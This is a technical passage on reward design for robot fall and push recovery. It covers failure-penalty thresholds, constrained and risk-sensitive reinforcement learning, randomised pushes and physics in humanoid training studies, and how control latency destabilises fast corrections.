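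Slips and pushes are different because they continue after training, and Q-learning takes them into account too. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) tested Q-learning on a grid with a lava square, where a random action replaced the controller's choice a quarter of the time. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. When the penalty for lava was small, the trained controllers ended many episodes in it. A large penalty made training take longer. A version that set its own penalty used a larger one and took longer routes as the floor became more slippery. Its failure rate still rose, because it started right next to the lava.

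### How large a penalty is large enough

Without random disturbances, a large enough penalty can prevent every avoidable failure. Massiani and colleagues prove that above some finite penalty, the best controllers never leave the viability kernel and do the original task as well as any controller that stays inside it. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory, because a controller that never fails never incurs it.

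The proof assumes that a robot outside the kernel fails within some fixed number of steps, T<sub>f</sub>. A sufficient penalty is then anything above

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

R<sub>U</sub> is the highest reward available in a doomed state. R<sub>out</sub> is the highest reward for a step that ends outside the kernel, and R<sub>in</sub> is the lowest reward for a step that ends inside it. V<sub>min</sub> is the lowest return that the best safe controller gets from any state in the kernel. The penalty has to outweigh any reward a doomed robot can still collect before it fails, plus the worst losses a safe robot may incur.

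The factor in front appears because the robot is penalised only when it hits the ground. If a fall takes 50 steps, the factor is 1.65 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 194 with 0.9. Massiani and colleagues conclude that when one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. On a humanoid, the designer could apply the penalty when the torso passes an angle from which the robot never recovers, rather than at impact.

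The failure penalty needed also depends on the other rewards. Massiani and colleagues show this with a simplified satellite that fires a thruster to stay at a certain distance from a planet. It fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded only resting exactly at the target, any penalty above zero was enough. When they instead gave a reward of 1 for being near the target distance at any speed, the penalty had to be 111. A satellite speeding past the target towards a crash also earned this reward, so some doomed states looked better than viable ones.

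With a different reward, which subtracted points when the satellite moved fast or used its thruster, the necessary penalty was 136. This reward is more like a recovery reward, because a delay penalty also lowers the robot's reward in states from which it can still avoid failure. A designer who raises c to get faster recoveries therefore usually has to raise P as well.

The threshold formula is hard to use on a real robot, since few designers know the viability kernel or the lowest return inside it. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a simpler one for deterministic systems. It needs only the highest and lowest rewards, the discount factor and a horizon H, the number of steps within which a doomed robot is sure to fail. They charge a penalty C at every step after a failure, for ever, and prove that the best controller always acts safely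 if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

In the running example, rewards range from −1 to 9. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed 2.06 per step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 206. This is much more than the example needs, because the formula covers the worst case, in which a doomed robot receives the highest reward at every step before it fails and a safe robot receives the lowest reward for ever.

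Thomas and colleagues built this penalty into an algorithm that learns a model of the robot and uses it to predict ten steps ahead. They trained four simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. The algorithm earned similar or higher rewards than several other safe-learning methods, with a fraction of the falls and other violations. Both the prediction and the penalty could have contributed to this result, but in a separate test they varied only the penalty, and larger values led to substantially fewer violations.

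### Falls that no penalty can remove

Suppose the careful step also fails once in a hundred times, because a second push can arrive at a bad moment. Its expected return becomes 0.99B − 6c − 0.01P. With B = 10 and c = 1, it still beats the lunge once P exceeds about 34. Raising P further doesn't change the robot's behaviour. At P = 1,000, the best controller's expected return has dropped to −6.1, and it still falls 1% of the time because the penalty can only affect which of the available responses it chooses, and all of them carry some risk.

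Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, study how to penalise dead ends, which are states from which the goal can't be reached. If the penalty is infinite and no plan is certain to avoid a dead end, every plan has an infinite expected cost and the planner can't rank them. They therefore redefine the infinite-penalty problem so that the planner first finds the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal, and then the lowest-cost plan that achieves it. They prove that every problem has a finite penalty above which ordinary cost minimisation gives exactly the same plans, and so makes failures as rare as possible.

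Below that threshold, actions with the same expected cost can differ greatly in risk. Kolobov and colleagues give an example with a dead-end penalty of 4 and two actions. One costs 3 and always reaches the goal. The other costs 1 and leads to the dead end half the time, so its expected cost is also 3. The planner therefore ranks the safe action no higher than the risky one, just as the robot in the running example ranks its two responses equally at P = 30.

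They know of no principled way to choose the penalty, but they find it easy to guess in practice. A penalty of 500 gave plans that were also optimal under the infinite-penalty rule in all the problems they tried, and finding these plans was at least ten times faster than solving the infinite-penalty version. Those problems were puzzles with known rules, and guessing is harder when nobody knows a robot's chances of falling in advance.

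Nangue Tasse and colleagues do propose a formula for random environments. With R<sub>min</sub> and R<sub>max</sub> as the lowest and highest rewards, the reward for failing should be just below

$$(R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

or below R<sub>min</sub>, if that is lower. D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish, and C, which they call controllability, is the smallest difference in failure probability between any two policies. The less the controller's choices affect the risk, the larger the penalty has to be. For the original running example, with D = 6 and C = 0.1, the formula gives a penalty of 600. Nangue Tasse and colleagues present this value as the exact threshold, but anything above 30 is enough in the example, so it is better treated as a cautious upper estimate.

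On a real robot, two policies can differ in risk by an arbitrarily small amount, so C is practically zero and the formula gives no usable value. The paper's algorithm instead sets the penalty during training, using the gap between the highest and lowest returns it has estimated so far.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their formula to random environments, but it doesn't seem to work. It is meant to stop the controller from choosing any action whose chance of eventual failure is at least p when a safer one exists. They assume that such an action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. The penalty then has to exceed a fraction whose denominator is qγ<sup>H</sup> − p. They note that q can't be larger than p, which makes the denominator negative and reverses the inequality. With rewards like those in the running example, no penalty satisfies the corrected condition.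 The safer action may fail with a probability close to p, so a larger penalty can lower its return as much as the risky action's.

Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to hold under random disturbances as long as the robot can still rule out failure from some states. Where it can't, as with a legged robot that may meet a push of any strength, they expect a failure penalty to make the controller worse at its task. The designer can still use a penalty, but has to set it according to how bad a fall is, knowing that the robot will sometimes fall.

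### What oversized penalties do to training

Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. They warn that an arbitrarily large one can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. Larger penalties do no harm in theory, but the theory describes the best possible controller, and training has to find that controller from a limited number of noisy runs.

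Part of the problem is that rare falls make other differences in the return hard to detect. Suppose two versions of the careful step both fall 1% of the time, and one recovers a single step faster. With B = 10, c = 1 and P = 50, it takes about 70 runs of each version before the typical random error in the comparison shrinks to the size of that one-step difference. With P = 10,000, it takes about two million. The delay penalty is still in the reward, but the algorithm can hardly detect its effect. Each fall also causes a huge correction to the estimated returns, which can make learning unstable.

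A large penalty can also teach the robot to stop trying. An untrained robot on its back might get up on one attempt in twenty, fail on one in five (through a violent impact, for example), and otherwise stay where it was. With c = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, lying still for ever has a return of −100. If we ignore the time the attempts take, trying until the robot either gets up or fails has an expected return of 2 − 0.8P. This is −38 at P = 50, so trying is better than lying still. At P = 200 it is −158, so lying still is better, and the robot never gets the practice that would make its attempts safer. The formula of Thomas and colleagues gives a penalty of 206, which guarantees safety for the best controller in a deterministic system but would be too high for this untrained robot.

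Experiments show milder forms of this caution. When Thomas and colleagues raised their penalty by hand, the robots had fewer accidents but took longer to learn their task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested their self-adjusting penalty on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. It collided far less often than robots trained with three established methods but earned less reward, and the researchers describe its behaviour as very risk-averse.

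One way to avoid this problem is to start with a moderate penalty and raise it as the controller improves. Massiani and colleagues mention augmented Lagrangian methods, which adjust the penalty step by step and keep it no larger than necessary.

A small penalty can be useful from the start. In *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated arm to push a peg into a hole with one millimetre of clearance. The reward included 200 for finishing, a small penalty for each step and a penalty of 10 for breaking a safety limit. Exceeding the limit on contact force, for example, counted as a collision and ended the episode. They trained each of eight versions of the controller three times with the safety penalty and three times without it. The versions differed in how the arm responded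 to contact and in how many settings the controller could adjust. The parallel versions combined position control with force control, while the admittance versions made the arm yield like a spring.

| Type of control | Number of outputs | Collisions with penalty | Collisions without | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 9 | 187 | 369 | 49% |
| Parallel | 14 | 121 | 206 | 41% |
| Parallel | 19 | 183 | 392 | 53% |
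| Parallel | 24 | 219 | 337 | 35% |
| Admittance | 8 | 326 | 455 | 28% |
| Admittance | 13, mostly stiffness | 350 | 408 | 14% |
| Admittance | 13, mostly position | 300 | 462 | 35% |
| Admittance | 18 | 451 | 457 | 1% |

The figures are average collisions per training session. Every version collided less often with the penalty, though the reduction ranged from more than half to almost nothing. Training was also faster. One of the better versions reached an episode reward of 100 after 12,000 steps with the penalty and 20,000 without it. With only three sessions per version, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

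The size of the effect is surprising, because a robot that collides already loses its chance of earning the bonus of 200. By the formula for acceptable risk, adding 10 to that loss should make little difference. The penalty probably helps because an untrained robot hardly ever finishes the task, so its estimates don't yet include the lost bonus. The penalty lowers its estimates for collisions immediately. In recovery training, a modest failure penalty could do the same until the robot has learned to earn the recovery bonus.

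### Limiting the risk directly

A designer often has a tolerable failure rate in mind and would find it more natural to state that rate than to search for a penalty that produces it. Suppose the robot in the running example may fall after at most 5% of pushes. The fastest controller within this limit lunges half the time and steps carefully otherwise, taking four steps on average. No penalty reliably produces this behaviour. When the penalty P is below 30, the best controller always lunges and falls 10% of the time, and when P is above 30, it never lunges. At exactly 30, every mixture of lunging and careful stepping has the same return, so training may settle on any of them.

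Massiani and colleagues prove that this is a general weakness of penalties when the designer allows some risk. The best controller under a risk limit usually has to choose randomly between a safer and a riskier action, and a penalty can allow the right mixture only by making the two actions equally good. They conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to such tasks.

The usual alternative is constrained reinforcement learning. The designer defines a cost, such as 1 for each fall, and a limit d. The algorithm then looks for the controller with the highest expected return whose expected cost stays within the limit. Many algorithms do this with a penalty that they adjust themselves, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026), in *COP-Q*, use a typical version, in which training alternates between two steps:

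$$\text{improve the controller on}\quad E[\text{return}] - \lambda\,\big(E[\text{cost}] - d\big)$$

$$\text{then raise } \lambda \text{ if } E[\text{cost}] > d, \text{ and lower it if } E[\text{cost}] < d$$

This spares the designer from guessing P, but the difficulty with mixtures remains. In the running example with a 5% limit, the robot lunges while λ is below 30, so it falls too often and λ rises. Once λ passes 30, the robot stops lunging and λ falls. Training can alternate between the two responses without settling on the mixture.

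The method also needs a reliable estimate of the expected cost, which usually comes from a second neural network called a safety critic. If the critic underestimates the danger, the robot takes too many risks. Designers often correct for this by biasing the estimate upwards, but that can make the robot too cautious. Li and colleagues argue that handling the uncertainty in reward and safety separately makes the estimates too pessimistic and slows learning. Their method accounts for how errors in the reward and safety estimates are related. It keeps the safety estimate cautious and corrects only the excess caution in the reward estimate. In tests on simulated walking and navigation, they report strong safety and learning at least as fast as that of other methods.

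Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, address the same problem by making the critic pessimistic mainly where it is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. One of their tests has a simulated car that must press buttons while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 5 per episode:

| Method | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | 7.5 | 10.3 |
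| Standard safety critic | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Uniformly pessimistic critic | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Critic of Bethell and colleagues | 7.7 | 6.3 |

Only the standard critic kept the average cost within the limit, and with it the car lost two thirds of its reward. The new critic produced the most reward but exceeded the limit, as it did in four of the six tasks. A limit in the problem statement therefore does not guarantee that the trained controller will stay within it, and the designer still has to measure how often the robot fails.

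*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Ganai, Gong and colleagues, raises two further objections to limits on expected cost. The limit often takes a lot of tuning, and because designers usually set it above zero, it permits some violations even in states where the robot could avoid them all. The paper's method instead estimates the probability that the robot will ever break a safety rule from its current state. Training focuses on the task where that probability is low, and on returning to safety with as little harm as possible where it is high.

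A risk-sensitive objective changes how the algorithm averages over outcomes. A common choice is conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst share of runs, where the designer chooses the share. In the running example with P = 20, the lunge has the higher ordinary average, 5 against 4. Over the worst half of runs, it averages only 2, while the careful step still returns 4. The lunge scores higher only if the share is above 75%. The share is easier to explain than a penalty, but it still doesn't specify the probability of falling.

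*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the designer set that probability directly. Its algorithm, RAPCPO, looks for the lowest-cost controller that, with probability at least p, reaches a target without entering an unsafe state. For recovery, the target would be the safe set, the unsafe states would be failures and the cost would be the delay. In the running example, the lunge has the shorter delay and is allowed at p = 0.9 but not at p = 0.99.

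The algorithm has to estimate the probability of success as it learns, but discounting lowers the estimate. A success after T steps counts as only γ<sup>T</sup> of a success, so at γ = 0.99 the robot that always gets up in 250 steps would appear to succeed only 8% of the time. The discounted estimate is a guaranteed lower bound on the true probability, but it is far too low to be useful here. Pan and colleagues therefore divide it by the average of γ<sup>T</sup> over successful runs. The result is much closer to the true probability, but it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

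The RAPCPO paper compares its method with others on several simulated robots, including a hopper and a two-legged runner with random noise added to their actions. On these two, RAPCPO reached the target more often than the alternatives, at a lower cost. Two of the competing methods set very strict limits on a cost at every step, and produced controllers so cautious that they seldom completed the task. A delay penalty is also a cost at every step, so a designer who uses such a method for recovery should put the limit on falls and leave the delay in the reward.

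The threshold p affected the hopper's behaviour but did not predict its success rate. Pan and colleagues set p to 0.5 in their main experiments, yet the hopper reached its target about 94% of the time, because the algorithm keeps improving the success rate even after it meets the threshold. With p = 0, the hopper barely moved, since standing nearly still had the lowest cost. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost. From 0.8 upwards, the cost rose sharply and the success rate hardly improved, because the noise in the hopper's actions made some failures very hard to avoid.

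## Training a controller under random disturbances

The values of B, c and P affect training only if the robot leaves the safe set while it trains, because under the basic reward every step that begins in the safe set earns zero. If nothing disturbs the simulated robot, every controller that can stand still has a return of zero, including those that would fall if pushed. The reward then does not favour controllers that recover well.

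The frequency of disturbances also affects how many episodes are needed to compare responses. In the running example with P = 50, the careful step has a return 2 higher than the lunge. If every episode contains a shove, it takes about 80 episodes of each response to reduce the typical random error in the comparison to 2. If only one episode in a hundred contains a shove, it takes about 8,600. Designers therefore push simulated robots far more often than anyone is likely to push real ones.

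A controller that is pushed often during training also learns to prepare for the next push. Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for Atalante, an exoskeleton that supports and moves the legs of people with disabilities. They found that a reward for staying near a normal standing posture was not enough, because the controller would give up some of that reward to be readier for the next push. Without a reward for foot placement, it learned to stand with its legs spread. They added a rule that ended the episode if the joints had not come close to the reference posture in the previous four seconds. This rule still let the robot move as far from that posture as a push required.

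### Random pushes and starting postures

A simulated push has a force, a duration, a direction and a starting time. Both the force and the duration affect how hard the push is to recover from. Multiplying them and dividing by the robot's mass gives the sudden change in velocity that the controller has to handle.

In one of the earlier studies, *On the Emergence of Whole-body Strategies from Humanoid Robot Push-recovery Learning*, Ferigo, Camoriano and colleagues (2021) used a simulated iCub, a child-sized humanoid of about 33 kg. They pushed its pelvis with a force of 200 newtons for 0.2 seconds, in a random direction, once every five seconds on average. Each push changed the robot's velocity by about 1.2 metres per second. Duburcq and colleagues pushed the much heavier Atalante with a force that rose to 800 newtons and fell again within 0.4 seconds. If the average force was half the peak,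 the change in velocity was about the same. These pushes came roughly every three seconds, with up to two seconds of random variation so that the controller could not learn their timing. Sometimes a second push arrived before the robot had recovered from the first.

The pushes must be strong enough to make the robot step, but it learns little from a push that takes it out of the viability kernel. After such a push, the robot falls whatever it does, so the failure penalty adds noise to the returns without favouring one response over another.

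The iCub controller withstood somewhat stronger pushes than it had trained on. It stayed up under horizontal pushes of up to 300 newtons from every direction, and up to 400 newtons from some. When 200-newton pushes arrived about every three seconds, it withstood an average of 17 in a row at the pelvis, where it had been pushed in training, but only 10 at the elbow and 5 at the chest.

Its reward already included an incentive for speed. One term, with a weight of 2, gave the centre of mass a target velocity towards the middle of the area under the feet. Larger weights went to keeping the pressure centred under the soles (20 for each foot), holding a reference posture (10) and keeping the centre of mass above the feet (10). A fall ended the episode with a reward of −10.

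Random starting postures also create disturbed states without a push. Ideally, the starting states would cover every state from which the robot can recover, but Duburcq and colleagues point out that nobody knows this set in advance. If the designer chooses every joint angle at random, the robot cannot recover from many of the resulting poses. Duburcq and colleagues instead started from states along recorded plans for standing, walking and turning, and added random errors. Ferigo and colleagues varied the iCub's joint angles and speeds around a standing pose. They began some episodes with the robot slightly above the ground, so it also learned to land.

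### Changing the physics and raising the difficulty

A controller that has trained on only one simulated robot can exploit its exact mass and friction. Designers use domain randomisation to prevent this: they draw such properties at random, usually once per episode. The ranges differ considerably between studies:

| Property | iCub | H1-2 | G1 in *RecoverFormer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.5 to 3 | 0.3 to 1.6 when static, 0.3 to 1.2 when sliding | 0.5 to 1.2 |
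| Mass | each part varies, with a standard deviation of 20% | distribution varies | fixed |
| Stiffness and damping of joint control | fixed | 75% to 125% of normal | fixed |
| Added command delay | 0 to 20 ms | 10 to 40 ms | none |

Wider randomisation ranges prepare the robot for more conditions but can make it slower, because a step that works on every floor in the range has to suit the most slippery one. Duburcq and colleagues avoided broad randomisation because they considered the resulting controllers more conservative than necessary. Instead, they relied on a detailed simulator and smooth commands, and the controller worked on several real Atalante units with different wearers. That evaluation was qualitative, so it gives no success rate to compare with broad randomisation.

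Too much variation at the start can also prevent learning. A curriculum avoids this by beginning with easy conditions and adding harder ones as the controller improves. For example, the designer can start with pushes that the robot almost always withstands and raise the maximum force whenever its success rate is high enough.

Poddar and colleagues trained the H1-2 in phases, varying other conditions as well as the pushes. In the first phase, the robot's simulated joints could exert ten times their real torque, which made it much easier to find ways of getting up. The second phase gradually introduced pushes, varied starting poses and changes in physics. Once the robot stood, a strong push knocked it over again, so that it practised falling and rising as one sequence. The last phase reduced the torque to its real limit and the range of joint movement to 90% of the real range.

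When Duburcq and colleagues raised the force of the pushes from 0 to 800 newtons within each episode, training settled early on a poor controller. They don't explain why, but an untrained robot falls soon after an episode starts, so it would have received mostly weak pushes. Raising the maximum force between rounds of training avoids this problem, because the robot can then receive a push of that strength at any point in an episode.

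### Pressure for speed in four humanoid controllers

Two of the four recent humanoid studies reward good posture at every step, one ties the robot's pace to recordings of people, and one sets target speeds. None of them uses a fixed penalty for delay.

The H1-2's reward for height, which makes time spent on the floor costly, is

$$r_{\text{height}} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(h-h^*)^2}{\sigma_h^2}\right)$$

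where h is the height of its centre of mass, h* the height when standing and σ<sub>h</sub> a number that sets how quickly the reward falls off. The reward for upward movement is proportional to speed. This seems to favour fast movement, but without discounting it adds up to a fixed amount per metre climbed, whether the robot rises quickly or slowly. The pressure for speed comes mainly from the height reward, and from the rule that ends the episode after two seconds without any rise. Poddar and colleagues don't give the numerical weights, so the cost of one second's delay is unknown.

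The H1-2 recovered in 93.4% of trials in the simulator it had trained in. Poddar and colleagues then tested it in a second simulator, MuJoCo, with stricter settings for friction and damping. A trial counted as a success if the robot's centre of mass stayed above 0.85 metres for at least a second with little vertical movement. Without pushes, the robot stood up from all five starting poses. With a push of 200 newtons, it still succeeded more than half the time from standing or squatting. From sitting or lying on its back, it succeeded less than a quarter of the time once pushes exceeded 100 newtons, and some recoveries took 9 seconds. Pushes high on the body were the hardest to recover from. Since the controller had trained with pushes of up to 300 newtons, these results suggest that part of its robustness depended on the details of the first simulator.

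In *RecoverFormer*, the G1 earns reward at every step for an upright torso, normal height, a standard pose and having both feet on the ground. It also earns a survival bonus, loses a little reward for large or abrupt commands, and loses 200 if a fall ends the episode. The paper gives no weights for the posture terms, but they again make a slow recovery cost more than a quick one. The controller trained on pushes of 50 to 200 newtons and faced these pushes on an open floor:

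| Test push (newtons) | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful recoveries | 100% | 100% | 85% | 79% | 68% | 68% |

The paper describes training pushes that last one control step (0.02 seconds) and test pushes that last 0.1 seconds. If both figures are right, even the weakest test push delivered more momentum than the strongest training push. That would be remarkable generalisation, but the description may instead be inaccurate.

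Other results are harder to explain. In a separate test with 150-newton pushes, the success rate was 93.5% with normal physics and 75.5% with 25% more upper-body mass. Adding low friction and a 30-millisecond lag to the extra mass raised the rate to 99%. The paper's explanation is that several simultaneous changes give the controller more evidence about the physics, but it is hard to see why a heavier, slower-responding robot on a slippery floor should do better than an unmodified one. With 200 episodes per condition, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The study also reports 100% success near walls, at forces up to 300 newtons, after training only on an open floor. It attributes this to a reward for useful hand contact, but that reward was active only when there were walls. The study includes no hardware tests and no tests with reward terms removed to measure their effect.

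Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, used nine recordings of people falling and getting up on flat ground. They kept about five poses per second and rewarded the G1 for matching them. A robot that lags behind the recording earns less, but so does one that runs ahead of it, so the recording sets a preferred pace. The main weights were:

| Reward term | Weight |
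|---|---|
| Position of body parts relative to the base of the robot | 1.25 |
| Rotation of body parts | 0.5 |
| Joint positions | 0.5 |
| Linear, angular and joint velocities | 0.125 each |
| Head height after recovery | 0.25 |
| Exceeding joint position limits | −10 |
| Abrupt changes in commands | −0.1 |

Training began on flat ground and moved to slopes, stairs and rough terrain. The simulator applied random pushes and occasionally cut the torque to some joints. A "teacher" controller trained first, with exact information about the terrain and the target poses. A "student" controller then learned to imitate the teacher using only a depth camera and the robot's internal sensors.

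The student stood up in 90.8% of simulated trials, taking 5.1 seconds on average, and recovered from falls in 91.3%, taking 5.5 seconds. The limit was 7.5 seconds. Azulay and colleagues changed what the matching reward measured but did not remove it. When the teacher had to match absolute positions, its success rate fell from 98.0% to 73.1% for standing up and from 96.3% to 70.4% for recovering from falls. Absolute positions are a poor target on uneven ground, where the robot has to place its limbs differently from the person in the recording.

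The controller was also tested on a real G1 robot, with five trials in each setting. In the fall tests, the controller stayed off until the robot had tilted by 20 degrees. With a version of the controller that didn't use a camera, the robot sometimes got up after its upper body had unsafely hit the ground or stairs. A score based only on success and recovery time would count those trials as good recoveries.

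Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ROOF*, studied a G1 lying under an obstacle such as a table or a board. It usually has to make room before it can stand, so trying to rise at once can make the situation worse. They trained it in three stages. The first took place on open ground and paid for upward speed. While the head was below 0.9 metres, this part of the reward was

$$\exp\!\left(-100\,\max(0,\,0.25-v)^2\right)$$

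where v is the upward speed of the head in metres per second. The value is 0.002 for a motionless robot, 0.37 at 0.15 metres per second, and 1 at 0.25 or above. Rising faster than that earns nothing extra. In the second stage, the target speed depended on how far the robot had risen, and moving too fast incurred a penalty.

The third stage added obstacles in half of the episodes. Rewards for posture, height, uprightness and head speed totalled at most 0.65 per step, and the algorithm multiplied this total by a score for how closely the movement resembled human recoveries. The robot earned up to 0.45 for making new room beneath the obstacle and another 0.60 at each step after it got clear. Lu and colleagues scaled all these weights by the length of a control step.

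Starting poses also became harder. In the first stage, 20% of episodes began with the robot low on the ground and 40% with it nearly standing. In the second stage, 40% began low and 20% nearly standing, and every obstacle episode began low. The simulator also varied friction, mass, motor strength and command delay, and pushed the robot at random.

For the tests, success meant standing within 20 seconds and staying up for another three. Lu and colleagues removed individual reward terms and retrained the controller each time. They tested it under one plate that could only move upwards and under others that could also slide or tip:

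| Reward | Success under lifting plate | Success under free plates | Foot slip (mm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.5% | 98.6% | 5.8 |
| No reward for making room | 18.9% | 83.0% | 8.6 |
| No penalty for moving feet when upright | 83.2% | 93.8% | 19.2 |
| No penalty for straining a stalled joint | 84.6% | 97.3% | 12.6 |

The reward for making room had by far the largest effect on success, especially when the robot could not push the plate aside. The two penalties mostly improved the quality of the recovery. These tests had no random pushes or sensor noise, so they don't measure how well the robot handles being pushed while getting up. Lu and colleagues don't report average recovery times.

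The real G1 stood up in all 20 attempts on open ground and in 95 of 150 attempts under obstacles. It succeeded in 27 of 35 attempts under a table, but in only 7 of 29 under a board and ladder, where the rungs could trap its arms. The robot had trained only with single plates, so it had never practised freeing a trapped arm.

### A reward that only penalises harm

Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025), in *SLAC*, used a safety reward with no recovery bonus. They trained a wheeled robot with two arms, first in a rough simulation and then on real tasks such as wiping a whiteboard. In simulation, it learned a set of short movements that it could later combine. The training reward paid for varied, controllable movements and added this safety term:

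$$r_{\text{safe}} = -0.01\lVert a\rVert^2 - 0.1\lVert a-a_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2 - 0.2\,I_{\text{collision}} - 0.05\,I_{\text{force}}$$

Here a is the current action and a<sub>prev</sub> is the previous one. Each I is 1 when the robot collides or experiences excessive force, and 0 otherwise. The collision penalty applies at each step, so a robot that stays in contact is penalised more than one that moves away. This acts as a small penalty for delay in ending a collision, but the robot gets no reward for escaping.

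The safety term alone would favour a robot that never moves, but the reward for varied movements prevents this. A wheeled robot can usually stop safely, but a humanoid that is tipping over can't. It may need to take a large, sudden step, which the first two penalties discourage.

The robot committed 5 safety violations in total during 50 minutes of real training on each of four tasks, compared with 45 when it learned from scratch on the real robot and 130 when it started from simulated task data. Hu and colleagues did not test their method without the safety term, so the experiment doesn't show how much the penalties contributed. Some of the improvement could come from restricting the robot to movements it had already learned.

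### How much is due to the reward

To separate the effects of the recovery reward and the disturbances, a designer would train four controllers: one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone. None of the humanoid studies does this. They remove parts of the reward, but they never remove the disturbances.

The Atalante study suggests that a simple reward can work almost as well as a detailed one when training includes suitable pushes. Duburcq and colleagues replaced their whole reward with +1 for every step and kept the pushes and the rules for ending an episode. Training went about as well for the first 25 million steps but was slower after that, and the final controller was slightly worse. The episode rules still gave the robot an incentive to recover, because missing the four-second deadline meant losing all later rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot would learn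 to recover without any incentive.

In the obstacle experiments, however, practice under obstacles did not guarantee a better result. When trained without the reward for making room, the G1 still practised under plates and could earn a reward for getting clear, but it succeeded in only 18.9% of trials under the lifting plate. Lu and colleagues also tested HoST, an earlier controller for standing up that had never trained with obstacles, and it succeeded in 59.8%, though the controllers differed in other ways too. The G1 probably did poorly because random actions seldom move the robot all the way out sideways, so it rarely received the reward for escaping. After a push, by contrast, random actions sometimes keep the robot upright for longer, so even a reward of +1 per step gives those actions a higher total.

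The H1-2 comparison can't settle the question, because it changed more than the reward.

Two studies provide indirect evidence that randomising physics during training helps. The G1 in *ROOF* trained with varied masses, and a 30% increase in the mass and inertia of its upper body lowered its success under the lifting plate from 88.5% to 85.5%. The G1 in *RecoverFormer* trained with a fixed mass, and a 25% increase lowered its success after a push by 18 percentage points. The tasks differ, and *RecoverFormer*'s unusual results make its figures less reliable. Still, the comparison is consistent with the idea that a controller tolerates changes better if it was trained on similar ones. The reward seems to matter most when the robot is unlikely to discover the right response by chance.

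### Why latency makes fast corrections unstable

Because of latency, a controller always acts on slightly old information. Alves Neto notes that even a small lag can destabilise an otherwise stable system.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the controller removes a fraction k of the tilt it senses at each step, but the reading is d steps old. The tilt x then follows

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-d}$$

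In a simulator without latency, a delay penalty favours k = 1, which removes the whole tilt in one step. Suppose the real robot has a lag of two steps and a push tilts it by 10 degrees. The controller does nothing for two steps because its readings are from before the push. It then removes 10 degrees, but the next two readings still show the 10-degree tilt, so it removes another 10 degrees each time and leaves the robot tilting 20 degrees the other way. The swings keep growing, and ten steps after the push the tilt has reached 40 degrees.

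With k = 0.3, the robot overshoots by only 2.6 degrees and then settles. In this model, the tilt dies away only if k is positive and

$$k < 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{4d+2}\right)$$

At 50 commands a second, this gives the following limits:

| Lag | Steps | Largest stable correction k |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.00 |
| 20 ms | 1 | 1.00 |
| 40 ms | 2 | 0.62 |
| 100 ms | 5 | 0.28 |
| 280 ms | 14 | 0.11 |

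The model leaves out gravity. A real humanoid has even less room for error because gravity tips a leaning robot further while it waits. If the simulator includes the lag, overcorrecting lowers the return during training, and the algorithm can find the fastest correction that still works.

The exact lag of a real robot is often unknown, so designers randomise it. Poddar and colleagues draw a command delay of between 10 and 40 milliseconds for each episode and keep it constant throughout. *DiAReL* (Malmir, Josifovski and colleagues, 2023) does the same with delays of up to about 0.3 seconds for a robot arm with two moving joints. A delay that is constant within each episode suits a robot whose lag changes little from moment to moment. Training for a wireless connection may need to include delays that change during the episode and occasional lost messages.

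With a random lag, a controller that sees only the latest reading has to use a correction that is gentle enough for the longest lag. It can do better if it remembers its recent commands. Those that the motors have not yet carried out will still affect the robot, so they are part of its state. The controller can subtract their expected effect before it decides on another correction. With an observation delay of d steps, it needs the latest reading and the commands issued since then:

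$$\tilde{s}_t = (s_{t-d},\, a_{t-1},\, \dots,\, a_{t-d})$$

The H1-2 controller receives only its previous command. With a 40-millisecond lag and a 20-millisecond control step, two commands can be on their way to the motors, but the controller's input includes only one of them. The controller in *RecoverFormer* receives one second of readings and commands. It trained without added latency, but a 30-millisecond lag lowered its success rate only from 93.5% to 89%. Alves Neto warns, however, that the additional inputs from a longer history can slow learning.

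Malmir and colleagues gave the arm's controller estimates of recent disturbances instead of its recent commands. They trained a separate network in a simulation without disturbances to predict which command would produce a given movement. They then estimated each disturbance as the difference between the predicted command and the one the controller had sent. In simulation and on the real arm, this version held its position near the target more steadily than versions given the current reading alone or with past commands. The task did not involve balance, so the benefit for a falling humanoid remains untested.

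A simulator tracks the robot's true current state, even when the controller receives an old reading. Malmir and colleagues obtained higher returns when they calculated the reward from the true state than when they delayed it along with the readings. For a recovery reward, this means giving the bonus when the robot returns to the safe set, even if the controller has not yet received the reading that shows it.

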